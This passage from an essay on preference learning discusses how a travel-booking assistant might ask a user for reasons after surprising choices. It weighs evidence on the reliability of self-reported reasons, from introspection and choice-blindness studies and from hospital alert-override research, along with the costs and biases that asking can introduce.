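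If Ana's weights have changed, the assistant should rely less on its older records, but if a value is missing, it should add a new feature to its model. To find out which, it can fit the earlier and later trips separately. In the retirement example, each half fits perfectly with its own weights. If Ana had instead begun to care about emissions, the later trips could still be hard to explain, but only if the train was both slower and more expensive than the flight on some of them. When the train is cheaper, a new concern for money would explain her choice just as well.

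## What a stated reason is worth as evidence

If Ana says she took the train to cut her emissions, the assistant can add emissions to its model as a feature. How much her answer should change its predictions depends on how far it can trust her explanation, because the reasons people give for their own choices can be polite, mistaken or made up on the spot.

### What moved her and what she says moved her

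Suppose again that Ana booked the train out of habit but sincerely believes that she wanted a relaxing journey. When the assistant asks why she booked it, she says that she is cutting her emissions, because that justification sounds better. If she had said that she wanted to relax, her answer would have been a confabulation, which is sincere but wrong. Her answer about emissions is both wrong and insincere. The assistant hears only her answer, so it cannot tell whether she is confabulating or being insincere.

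When someone says she took the train "because it's greener", she may mean that she chose it for its lower emissions, or only that the choice was defensible. Her wording fits both, and the train is greener in both cases, so the answer doesn't show why she chose it.

A justification is still evidence about Ana's values. People usually defend an action by citing something they think counts in its favour, so she probably does regard lower emissions as a good thing. But her justification doesn't show how much they matter to her. If lower emissions were her actual reason, they were worth at least 294 euros to her on this trip, by the model's weights. If she thought of them only afterwards, they might be worth five euros, and an assistant that treated her answer as her actual reason would start proposing eight-hour detours.

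### Answers that turn the question down

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe built an account of action around the question "Why?" She counted an action as intentional if the question, meant as a request for a reason for acting, applies to it. Someone who knocks over a cup because a face at the window made them jump can say what caused it, but had no reason for doing it.

People can reject the question "why?" by answering "I was not aware I was doing that". Anscombe points out that people can know what they are doing under one description and not under another. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's. If Ana tapped the wrong row, she knew she was booking a trip but not that she was booking the train, so she has no reason to give when asked "why the train?"

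By contrast, Anscombe holds that the question "Why?" still applies when the answer is "For no particular reason", just as the question of how much money you have in your pocket still applies when the answer is "None". Ana meant to book the train but had no further purpose, which suggests a habit or a toss-up.

A system that asks for reasons has to accept "I didn't mean to" and "no particular reason" as answers. At the earlier base rates, slips, wavering and habits account for 57% of Ana's surprising train bookings. If the assistant's menu offers only "comfort", "cost" and "environment", all of those bookings will produce a false value. A blank box is probably not enough either, since Mazar and Wood found that people tend to overlook habit when they explain what they did. The assistant should therefore offer both answers itself, but treat "no particular reason" as weak evidence, because a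 busy person will tap it to dismiss the question.

Anscombe also allows reasons that concern the past instead of the future, such as revenge or gratitude. "The airline lost my bag last time and never apologised" is a good reason for taking the train. A model that scores trips only by their outcomes cannot represent it.

### Evidence that people misreport their reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the classic case against trusting people's explanations. In one experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

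In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had picked to bring a particular answer to mind later. Learning "ocean–moon", for instance, should make people more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The word pairs raised the frequency of such answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

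People also credited influences that had no effect. Students read a harrowing scene from a novel, with or without a passage describing a messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moved they were, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the scene's impact.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that when people are asked why they did something, they judge which causes would plausibly lead to such an action instead of looking inward. A stranger could make that judgment equally well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this prediction by having participants read a woman's job application and rate her on four qualities. The researchers had varied five details, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. Participants then said how each detail had affected their ratings, and people who had never seen the application guessed those effects.

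For ratings of intelligence, participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly. So participants reported the effects accurately only when outsiders could also guess them.

If Ana answers that way, her mention of emissions is suspect, because cutting them is the stock reason for taking a train. She might give that reason whatever her real one was, and a stranger might guess it too. "I had my cello with me" is better evidence, since few people would say it unless it was true.

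These experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they say their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The details the researchers varied were often only part of the cause, so participants may have been right that something else mattered more. Critics who reanalysed the job application data with different statistics found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them.

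A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics about the stockings are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. One way to develop the point is that a shopper may correctly report choosing a pair because it seemed the best made, without knowing that its position made it seem so. Ana could likewise be right that the train looked like the better trip, without knowing that it looked better because the app listed it first. The assistant has the order of the list on record, so it can check whether she tends to pick the top option without asking her.

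### People who defend choices they did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify individual people giving reasons that could not be true. An experimenter showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead.

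Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps on the spot, and at most 26% if we include cases where they said afterwards that something had been wrong. When they missed a swap, they generally explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. A participant who had chosen a blonde woman might say they picked the face for its dark hair. A few explanations fit the original choice instead, such as praise for a woman's smile when the photograph in the participant's hand showed a solemn face.

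The researchers called this choice blindness. Others have since found it with different materials, but detection rates vary widely. Participants detected 40.5% of 264 swaps in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants detected 19% at once and 61% at some point. People don't seem to detect many more changes when they care about the subject. Adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* caught 11% of manipulations at once when the material was highly relevant to them and 10% when it wasn't.

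The most serious challenge is that people may notice the swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two photographs on a computer, which eight times showed them the one they had not chosen. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps straight away. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants identified more than four-fifths of the swaps they had let pass, with few false alarms. Their pupils had widened at the swapped photographs whether or not they objected.

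The evidence was weaker for faces, which the original experiment had used. The 23 participants in a second experiment objected to 60% of the swaps but later identified only 29% of the ones they had let pass, although their pupils had again widened. Johansson has also rejected this explanation for the original result. He told the British Psychological Society in an interview that participants' accounts afterwards showed they had not simply been afraid to speak up.

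Even if Grassi and colleagues are right, their finding is better evidence for self-knowledge than for the reliability of stated reasons. Ten of the 41 participants never objected to a swap. Eight of those ten said they had given reasons for photographs they knew they hadn't chosen, and nine had assumed that the swaps were part of the experiment. Anyone who relied on these participants' explanations would have been misled, even though the participants weren't blind to their own choices.

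This matters when the assistant's records are wrong. If it has misread a confirmation email and asks Ana why she took a train she never took, she may well give a reason. It should first show her the booking and ask whether it is correct. Ana may also correct the assistant more readily if it admits that it could be mistaken than if it sounds confident. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which people were more likely to report a swap when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

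### When people report their reasons accurately

The best recent evidence for self-reports comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices, each between two rental homes described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers fitted a choice model to the 100 choices, much as Ana's assistant does with her bookings, and compared the fitted weights with the reported ones.

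For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two sets of weights. It averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study where people chose between real films. Around half of the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and senior faculty guessed 0.32.

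The study also applied Nisbett and Wilson's test of whether people know more about their choices than an observer does. Observers saw all of a participant's choices and earned more money for more accurate guesses about the weights. Participants' own reports were still more accurate, with correlations higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. That is hard to explain if the reports come only from people watching their own behaviour or repeating common beliefs about choosing a home.

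Morris and colleagues argue that older studies underestimated people because they assumed everyone chooses by adding up weighted attributes. Only 40% of the participants in the new studies chose that way, and the rest used shortcuts such as basing the decision on one attribute. People were worse at describing these methods than at reporting weights. Between 35% and 47% identified their whole method correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

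These results are strong evidence that Ana's assistant can learn how she trades price against time by asking her. They are weaker evidence that it can learn about emissions this way, because the researchers showed participants all nine attributes in a table, so nobody had to name one that was missing. The researchers also told participants beforehand to pay attention to how they were choosing, and expecting a question may change the choice. Each report summed up 100 choices, whereas the assistant asks about one.

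Accuracy also varied from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the researchers' measures reliably predicted it, including people's ratings of their own insight. The assistant therefore can't find out how reliable Ana is by asking her. It would have to keep a record of how well her past answers predicted what she did next.

Nisbett and Wilson's conditions for accuracy fit these results fairly well. They expect people to be right when the true cause is easy to notice, seems plausible, and has few plausible rivals. They also expect accuracy to fall with time, because people forget what was in front of them and give a stock explanation instead. So if the assistant waits for a second train booking to filter out noise, it should ask about the second booking, not the first.

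### Whether surprising actions are harder to explain

Asking people for reasons only when their actions surprise a model depends on how well they can explain their least typical actions. No experiment appears to have compared how accurately the same people explain their typical and atypical choices. Morris and colleagues estimated one set of weights for each person from all of that person's choices, so we can't tell from their results whether the reports were accurate for the atypical ones.

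There are good grounds to expect worse explanations. More than half of Ana's surprising bookings come from slips, wavering or habit, and lack the kind of reason we look for when we ask "why?" Nisbett and Wilson add that people expect large effects to have large causes. People with insomnia, for example, blamed stress or anxiety and overlooked causes such as an overheated bedroom. Eight extra hours of travel seem to need an important reason, so Ana may name a value when the real cause was the website she happened to open.

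But people are also more likely to have thought about an unusual action, as Wood and colleagues' diary study suggested. In the choice-blindness experiment, participants who could take as long as they liked noticed more swaps than those who had two or five seconds, which suggests that people keep better track of a choice they have had time to consider. A reason strong enough to outweigh eight hours and 30 euros, such as travelling with a cello, should also be easy to notice and remember.

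Both arguments seem right, because they describe different bookings. A surprising action is more likely than an ordinary one to have no reason behind it, and also more likely to have a reason that the person consciously weighed. The average reliability of the answers depends on the mix of these two kinds, which will differ between a one-tap app and a travel agent's desk.

Average reliability is also the wrong thing to compare. If Ana explained every flight by saying it was cheaper and quicker, she would be right about 92% of the time at the earlier base rates, even with no insight into herself. The assistant would learn almost nothing, because it already expected that reason. Her explanations of train bookings will be wrong more often, but the assistant will still learn more from them.

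Researchers could settle the question by adapting Morris and colleagues' task to introduce a known cause for some unusual choices, then asking people to explain both those choices and their ordinary ones. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to guess that people can explain their surprising actions when they are deliberate, but they probably can't explain the others.

### Updating on Ana's answer

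The assistant doesn't have to choose between believing Ana and ignoring her. It can treat her answer as a noisy observation, like a booking. To keep the example simple, suppose that emissions are the only value missing from the model. After the train booking, the chance that they were the cause is 19%. Suppose that Ana cites emissions 70% of the time if they were the cause and 20% of the time if they weren't. Bayes' theorem then gives

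$$P(\text{emissions} \mid \text{answer}) = \frac{0.19 \times 0.7}{0.19 \times 0.7 + 0.81 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.133}{0.295} \approx 45\%$$

Her answer more than doubles the probability that this reason moved her, but the probability is still slightly below 50%. If she gives any other answer, it falls to 8%.

The result depends most on the 20%, the rate at which Ana cites emissions falsely. If that rate is 5%, the probability is 77%. If she lives among people who admire train travel and the rate is 40%, the probability is 29%. If she would cite emissions 70% of the time whatever the cause, her answer is no evidence and the probability stays at 19%.

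False answers are also more likely after some causes than others. The invented figures in this table average out at about 20% for the three rows in which emissions were not the cause:

| What decided the trip | Before her answer | Chance that she cites emissions | After she cites them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 19% | 70% | 45% |
| Habit | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| Unseen circumstance | 24% | 15% | 12% |
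| Price and duration, as modelled | 34% | 10% | 11% |

Habit is now the main rival explanation, because if Ana chose out of habit, she would have no particular reason to report and could easily give a stock one. If the assistant had first asked whether she compared the train with the flight, and she had truthfully said yes, it could have removed the habit row, and the probability that emissions were her reason would have been 66% instead of 45%.

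Her next similar trip is a further test. Suppose any unseen circumstance has passed, so the train's chance in that row is back to 5%, and the other chances of taking the train are unchanged. If Ana takes the train again, the probability of emissions rises from 45% to 68%. If she flies, it drops to 19%, where it stood before she said anything.

Asking Ana again is a weaker test than watching what she does. Two independent answers would take the probability to 74%, but she will remember what she said last time and may repeat it. She may even have convinced herself that it is true. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people in choice blindness experiments have shown an increased preference for the swapped-in option soon afterwards.

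At 45%, the assistant shouldn't rebuild its model of Ana's values around emissions. It could show her the lowest-emission option next to her usual flight, so that if her answer was wrong, she would only have to glance at one extra option.

The calculation also gives some support to asking for reasons after surprises. After an expected flight, the chance that a missing value played a part is only 0.7%. With the same error rates, an answer that named one would raise that chance to only 2.4%. A stated reason is useful evidence only when there is already some cause to suspect a missing value, as there is after a surprising booking.

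### Turning answers into rules

Written motivations improved the value rankings in the Dutch energy survey, and machine learning researchers have found that reasons can help even when they cover only rare cases. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, trained image classifiers with explanations that highlighted the part of a picture that decided its label. In one test, the classifier learned from 50 pictures of triangles, of which only five pointed upwards, and was then tested on the same rule with pentagons. It scored 57% without explanations, 62% with explanations for the five rare pictures, and 80% with explanations for all 50. Explaining only the rare cases therefore gave a small part of the benefit. The explanations were correct by design, so the experiment was about as favourable to reasons as it could be.

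CLIPR, a system that Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, introduced in May 2026, is closer to what Ana's assistant would need. It turns conversation into a short list of written rules and decides when to ask for more:

1. A language model looks at sample requests, such as "get me something to drink", and finds what the options differ in, such as temperature or sweetness.
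2. It asks the user about these differences and writes rules from the answers, for example "always serve drinks cold".
3. It acts on the rules, and the user accepts or corrects each decision.
4. If accuracy on a batch of decisions falls unusually far below its past average, the system considers whether the rules have a gap and may ask the user another question.
5. It adopts a revised rule only if the revision does at least as well on decisions that the user has already judged.

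In most tests, "unusually far" meant more than 1.5 standard deviations. If accuracy had averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 8 points, the system could ask once a batch fell below 68%. This is a form of surprise-triggered asking in which the surprise is a run of mistakes instead of a single action.

Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CLIPR with several other systems. GATE also asks open-ended questions but works from the transcript without writing rules. CIPHER infers preferences from the user's corrections. The figures show how often each system picked the preferred option, using the better of two versions of CIPHER where the researchers tested both:

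| Test | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests, simulated users | 83% | 64% | 73% |
| Tidying a house, simulated users | 48% | 34% | 44% |
| Fetching objects, simulated users | 67% | 60% | 58% |
| Kitchen requests, 30 people | 84% | 70% | 61% |
| The same people, unfamiliar kinds of request | 87% | 85% | 81% |

CLIPR also needed up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER, and participants found it took less effort. But its lead over GATE on unfamiliar requests was not statistically significant.

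The results provide little evidence about confabulation. A language model played the simulated users, with a fixed list of preferences and instructions never to invent others, so the simulation did not include people who don't know what they want. Of the 30 real participants, 97% agreed that the rules represented their preferences, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because people in choice-blindness experiments often endorsed choices they had not made.

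Hyk and Saisubramanian tested the effect of wrong answers by having simulated users contradict their true preferences when the system asked follow-up questions. Across the three sets of tasks, the check in step 5 rejected 25 of the 33 revisions the system proposed. Accuracy was 2 to 11 percentage points higher with the check than without it.

But checking a stated reason against past decisions catches contradictions more easily than confabulations, because people make up reasons that fit what they did. If Ana says she takes the train every week because she likes to relax, the rule "prefer relaxing journeys" will fit all her train bookings on that route, even if she took the train only out of habit.

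The same check could reject a true reason. Suppose the assistant turns Ana's answer into the rule "prefer trains, to cut emissions". She flew on 19 of her last 20 trips, so the rule would fit her record far worse than the old model. If she began to care about emissions last month, the assistant would reject a correct rule. CLIPR assumes that preferences stay the same while it is in use, and Hyk and Saisubramanian leave more complex, conditional preferences to future work.

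A rule can also go beyond what the person said. Participants in *AI and My Values* objected when the language model made too much of things they had mentioned in passing, and its profiles tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. When Ana says "I'm trying to cut my emissions", she could mean that she will always take the train, that she will take it when the journey is under ten hours, or that she has promised herself one fewer flight this year. Before writing a rule, the assistant could ask her about a concrete case, such as whether she would still take the train if it cost 100 euros more. It could then check the rule against her next bookings.

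## What being asked for reasons costs and changes

Ana could now face several questions about a single booking. Each takes only a few seconds to answer, but being asked can burden her in other ways and change what she does next. Hospitals have the longest experience of this, as their software regularly prompts doctors for a reason when they go against its advice.

### Reasons for overriding a warning

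If a doctor orders a drug that interacts with one the patient already takes, the ordering software may interrupt with an alert. The doctor can usually override the alert instead of changing the order, but the software often prompts for a reason, which the doctor picks from a menu or types. One purpose of the prompt is to document that the doctor knew about the risk.

Physicians override about 90% of drug-interaction alerts, according to pooled results published in 2024 (95% confidence interval 85 to 95%). O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, who reviewed 44 studies of these alerts, note that researchers often link poor acceptance to alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they see so many warnings. But physicians may be right to ignore many of the warnings. Reviewers in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* judged only 28 of 382 medication alerts (7.3%)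 clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share among all alerts was probably higher.

The reasons that people enter are mostly uninformative. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals, where the menu had eleven options:

- In 37.7% of overrides, the user selected no reason.
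- In 43.3%, the user selected "physician approved override".
- In 7.8%, the user selected "physician reviewed drug interaction".
- In under 0.5%, the user typed something, and 68% of these entries were nonsense, such as a single letter or "Gjgfh".

Only about one override in a thousand came with a readable typed reason. The most popular menu option identifies who made the decision but not why, as do some of the readable entries, such as "allowed by doctor".

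Users wrote more in response to an alert about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, they overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts and typed 98 comments, about one for every eight overrides. Some said the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug. Others disagreed with the recommendation, left the decision to another doctor or complained about the interruption.

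Complaints can be useful too. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) read the comments that users had typed when overriding alerts, looking for faults in the rules behind the alerts. They found malfunctions in 26% of all the active rules, and searching the comments for a list of irritable words was an effective way to find the broken ones. Similarly, if Ana responded to a question about her train booking with "Why do you keep asking me this?", her answer would explain little about the booking, but it would be a good sign that something is wrong with the assistant's model or its threshold.

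Ana has less cause for fatigue than a doctor, though the rates are similar. The hospital system in *Appropriateness of Alerts* raised an alert for 10.5% of medication orders, and at the earlier base rates Ana's assistant would ask about 13% of her trips. But the hospital's alerts totaled 39,286 in 11 months, while Ana would get a question about every eight trips. The number of questions a person gets in a day probably matters more than the share of their actions that prompt one. An assistant that also handled her shopping, messages and calendar could ask questions as often as a hospital system raises alerts.

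### Alerts about improbable treatment

Most hospital alerts follow rules that experts wrote in advance. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, replaced the rules with a measure of surprise. They used the records of 2,878 heart surgery patients to build a separate model for each of several hundred drugs and laboratory tests. Each model estimates the probability that doctors will take an action y when a patient is in condition x, and the action's anomaly score is

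$$\text{Anom}(x, y) = 1 - P(y \mid x)$$

Leaving something out counts as an action. If doctors give heparin, which prevents blood clots, to 95% of patients in a certain condition, withholding it has an anomaly score of 0.95.

The system then waits a day and scores the same action against the patient's new condition. The alert score is the lower of the two scores. If the patient has changed so much that 30% of similar patients would now go without heparin, the second score is 0.70, and so is the alert score. An action therefore produces a strong alert only if it looks odd given each day's information, but the doctor does not have to repeat it.

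The researchers ran the models on 1,608 later patients and chose 222 alerts for 15 doctors to review in groups of three. An alert counted as useful if at least two of the three thought so. By this standard, 121 alerts (55%) were useful, and the share rose from 25% for the weakest alerts to 66% for the strongest. Alerts about missing laboratory tests were useful more often (66%) than alerts about missing drugs (40%). The doctors often disagreed with each other, and the researchers had deliberately chosen more of the high-scoring alerts, so a hospital should not expect the 55% figure to hold at any particular threshold. In the group's later test on intensive care patients, 44 to 71% of alerts were useful, and the share was higher when the system raised fewer alerts.

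These percentages are much higher than the 19% of surprising train bookings that came from a missing value in Ana's example, but they measure something else. Two alerts show the difference. In one, a patient's order for a thyroid drug ran out after a week, and nobody renewed it when the hospital stay went on longer. The reviewers counted that alert as correct. In the other, the system recommended heparin for a patient whom doctors had just taken back to surgery because of bleeding. The bleeding appeared only in the written notes, which the model did not use, and the reviewers counted the alert as false.

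A system trying to learn what doctors care about would learn more by asking about the second alert. The doctor's answer would reveal a circumstance missing from the system's model, while asking about the first would reveal only an oversight. Hauskrecht and colleagues measured how often the doctor had made a mistake, but questions triggered by surprise are most useful when the model is wrong. Some of the alerts they counted as false would therefore be successes for Ana's assistant.

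Their models also describe what doctors in general do, not what one doctor values. A doctor with an unusual but well-founded approach would trigger alerts repeatedly, because one person's decisions barely change the average. Other experts can judge that approach by what is good for the patient, but only Ana can judge whether eight hours on a train are worth it to her. If her assistant took its probabilities from other travellers, it would question her most about the ways she differs from them.

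### Doctors who had to justify antibiotics

In hospitals, asking for a reason is often a formality. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested whether it could change what doctors do. The trial aimed to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for conditions such as flu and acute bronchitis, for which guidelines advise against them. It involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles and lasted 18 months. The researchers randomly assigned the practices to one or more of three measures, or to none:

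- **Suggested alternatives.** The records software proposed treatments other than antibiotics.
- **Accountable justification.** The software prompted clinicians to write a justification for prescribing an antibiotic.
- **Peer comparison.** Clinicians received a monthly email comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the best performers.

A pilot by Persell and colleagues had used the same three measures. According to *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, its justification prompt summarised the guidelines and told clinicians that their answer would go into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If they wrote nothing, the record would show that they had given no justification. Clinicians who cancelled the antibiotic did not have to write anything.

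In the main trial, inappropriate prescribing fell in every group, including the control group, but it fell significantly more with justification and with peer comparison. The researchers then removed all three measures and followed the clinicians for another year. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* gives the rates of inappropriate prescribing at the start and end of that year:

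| Measure during the trial | When the measures stopped | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

After a year without the prompts, the justification group no longer differed significantly from the control group, while the peer comparison group still did. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, and that peer comparison may have made careful prescribing part of their self-image. If so, having to give reasons changed what clinicians did while the prompts lasted but did little to change what they cared about.

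The evidence is mixed. In the pilot, inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, but *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that none of the three measures significantly affected it. All the clinicians had taken an educational module and knew they were in a trial, which may have been enough to cause the fall. There is also little evidence that requiring a reason makes prescribers accept more of the ordinary alerts described earlier. The antibiotic prompt may have worked because colleagues could read the answer, or because it repeated the guidelines, and the trial can't separate these effects from the effect of asking for a reason.

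### How asking can bias the model

Meeker and colleagues wanted doctors to change their behaviour. Ana's assistant is meant to learn from her behaviour, so changing it would be a problem. She has a new reason to fly if she knows that the assistant will ask her to explain a train booking but not a flight.

The time it takes to answer gives Ana very little reason to avoid the train. At the value model's weights, 15 seconds of her time are worth about 14 cents. Embarrassment could matter much more. Suppose the prospect of explaining herself halves the odds that she takes the train. The chance that she takes it then falls from 5% to 2.6%, the same drop that a 69-euro fare increase would cause. For comparison, when the antibiotic trial ended, the odds of an inappropriate prescription in the justification group were about 40% of those in the control group, although the prompt may not have caused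 the whole gap.

The assistant doesn't know that being asked for reasons makes the train less appealing to Ana, so it misreads the missing train trips. When it refits the model, the utility gap between flight and train grows from 2.94 to 3.64. It will overestimate how much Ana cares about money and time by about a quarter, or conclude that she chooses more reliably than she does. A calibration check would not reveal the error, because the new predictions are correct for as long as the assistant keeps asking. Ana would have become easier to predict, so the assistant would appear to know her better.

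A threshold makes the distortion uneven. Suppose Ana would take the train 11% of the time on one route and 9% on another. With a threshold of 10%, the assistant asks for her reasons only on the second route, and she takes the train there only 4.7% of the time. The assistant would then see her behave very differently on two routes that she regards as nearly the same. If it later stopped asking, she would take the train on the second route about twice as often as it had come to expect, and it might mistake this for a change in her values.

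The designer could estimate the effect by telling travellers that the assistant won't ask for reasons about certain randomly chosen trips, then comparing their choices on those trips with their choices on the rest. Travellers have to be told in advance because the prospect of a question is what puts them off. Detecting a drop from 5% to 2.6% would take roughly 1,000 trips of each kind, so a company could do this across its customers but not for Ana alone.

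### What a question gives away

Ana also learns something about the assistant from its questions. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, studied what people infer from a robot's questions. Their robot learns by showing someone two movements and asking which they prefer. If the movements differ in height but both stack the dishes correctly, a person will probably conclude that the robot knows where the dishes go and is unsure how high to carry them.

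They describe the robot's knowledge by a list z, which contains the average and the standard deviation of each feature in the behaviour it has learned so far. The person is assumed to expect questions that resemble this list:

$$P(Q \mid z) \propto \exp\left(-\lVert (\mu_Q, \sigma_Q) - z \rVert^2\right)$$

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the averages and standard deviations of the features in the movements shown in question Q. Suppose the robot is certain that dishes should be stacked with no error (average 0, deviation 0) but unsure about height (average 0.5, deviation 0.3). A question with heights of 0.2 and 0.8 and perfect stacking in both movements matches z exactly. If the second movement instead misses the stack by a distance of 1, the stacking average and deviation both become 0.5. The squared difference is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A robot with this knowledge would be only 61% as likely to ask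 that question, so a person who is asked it will start to suspect that the robot doesn't know where the dishes go.

In an online survey, 50 people watched sequences of questions that the researchers had chosen to reveal what the robot knew, and correctly identified which of three preferences it was unsure about. In another experiment, ten people taught a robot and could stop whenever they thought it was ready, which it typically was after two to four questions. When the robot chose questions only to learn as much as possible, it misled people, and they kept going to the limit of twelve. When it balanced learning against revealing what it knew, they generally stopped after about six. In an earlier experiment with ten other people, the robot had learned about equally well with either way of choosing questions.

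By the same reasoning, asking "why the train?" reveals that the assistant expected a flight. If it never asks about flights, Ana may also conclude that it understands why she flies, which could be wrong. She may even conclude that it regards the train as a mistake. Habibian and colleagues did not test that, because their robot asked people to compare movements rather than explain something they had done.

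No experiment appears to have tested whether people sense disapproval when a system asks "why?" only about their unusual actions. Indirect evidence suggests they could. Meeker and colleagues used a request for reasons to discourage prescriptions, and the Saudi entry "allowed by doctor" sounds like an answer to whether something was permitted rather than why it was done. But participants in Habibian and colleagues' study found the more revealing robot's questions easier to answer and better focused, so people don't seem to resent a question merely because it shows what a system hasn't understood.

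The wording of the question may make a difference. The assistant could ask Ana, "I expected you to fly, because the flight was cheaper and quicker. What did I miss?" This shows her what the assistant already knows and suggests that the mistake is in its model rather than her booking. It also discourages her from answering that she wanted a cheap trip, which the assistant could already rule out. But it assumes she had a reason that the assistant missed, so it doesn't suit cases where she booked by mistake.

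### Whether giving reasons changes preferences

Even a friendly question makes Ana think about why she took the train, and thinking about reasons can change what people prefer. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to taste and rate strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did gave ratings that matched experts' ratings less closely than those of students who did not. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Students who analysed their reasons and students who rated every attribute of every course both made choices that matched expert opinion less well than a control group's choices.

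Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons can draw people's attention to criteria that are not the best ones, and that people then choose by those criteria. They suggest that rating many attributes can instead make all the options look more alike. Ana might similarly settle on emissions because they were easy to mention, then give them more weight on her next trip than she would have if nobody had asked.

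Agreement with experts is a debatable standard for jam, since a student who likes a jam that experts dislike isn't making a mistake. The first study was also small. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that a changed attitude isn't necessarily worse, and might even be better informed and less impulsive. But they worry that reflection can disrupt the satisfactory preferences people often form when left alone.

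Even a change for the better makes the evidence harder for the assistant to interpret. After Ana cited emissions, the chance that they had influenced her choice was 45%. A second train booking raised it to 68%, assuming that her answer had no effect on that booking. But if giving this reason leads her to take the train on a quarter of the occasions when she would otherwise have flown, the second booking raises the chance only to 59%, because she might have booked the train to live up to what she said.

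This can also stop being an error. If Ana hadn't thought about emissions when she booked, but keeps taking the train because the question led her to decide that they matter, she now cares about them. The assistant would be right to add emissions to its model, even though they don't explain the first booking. It would also have helped create the value it set out to discover. A leading question such as "Was it to cut your emissions?" would make this more likely than an open one.

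### What an answer discloses

Ana's booking shows where she went and how, but her answer might reveal an ear infection, a job interview or a family crisis. Asking when a booking is surprising makes such disclosures more likely, because people often depart from their routines when something has happened to them. At the earlier base rates, an unseen circumstance or belief explains 24% of surprising train bookings but only 3% of flights. The rule therefore leads to questions about the trips that Ana is more likely to want to keep private.

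An answer can also expose other people. Some comments that users typed into the hospital systems were about patients, including one who was struggling with refills. What people are willing to say also depends on who will read it. The antibiotic prompt pressured clinicians by showing their answers to colleagues. If Ana's employer can read her travel records, she may answer "personal reasons" every time. That would protect her privacy, but the assistant would learn as little from it as from "physician approved override".

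The assistant can often get what it needs without asking for the reason. After the train booking, it could ask Ana whether to suggest flights again for her next trip. If she had an ear infection, she could answer "yes, from next month" without mentioning her health. If she says no, something lasting has probably changed, and the assistant can ask whether she would like to say what it should take into account. It would learn less about passing circumstances this way. For example, it would never learn about the cello if she expected to travel without it next time.

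## Expected actions and other ways to choose questions

All the questions discussed so far come after a surprising booking. When Ana flies, as predicted, the assistant doesn't ask why, and it could predict her bookings correctly for years while being wrong about her reasons.

### Right predictions for wrong reasons

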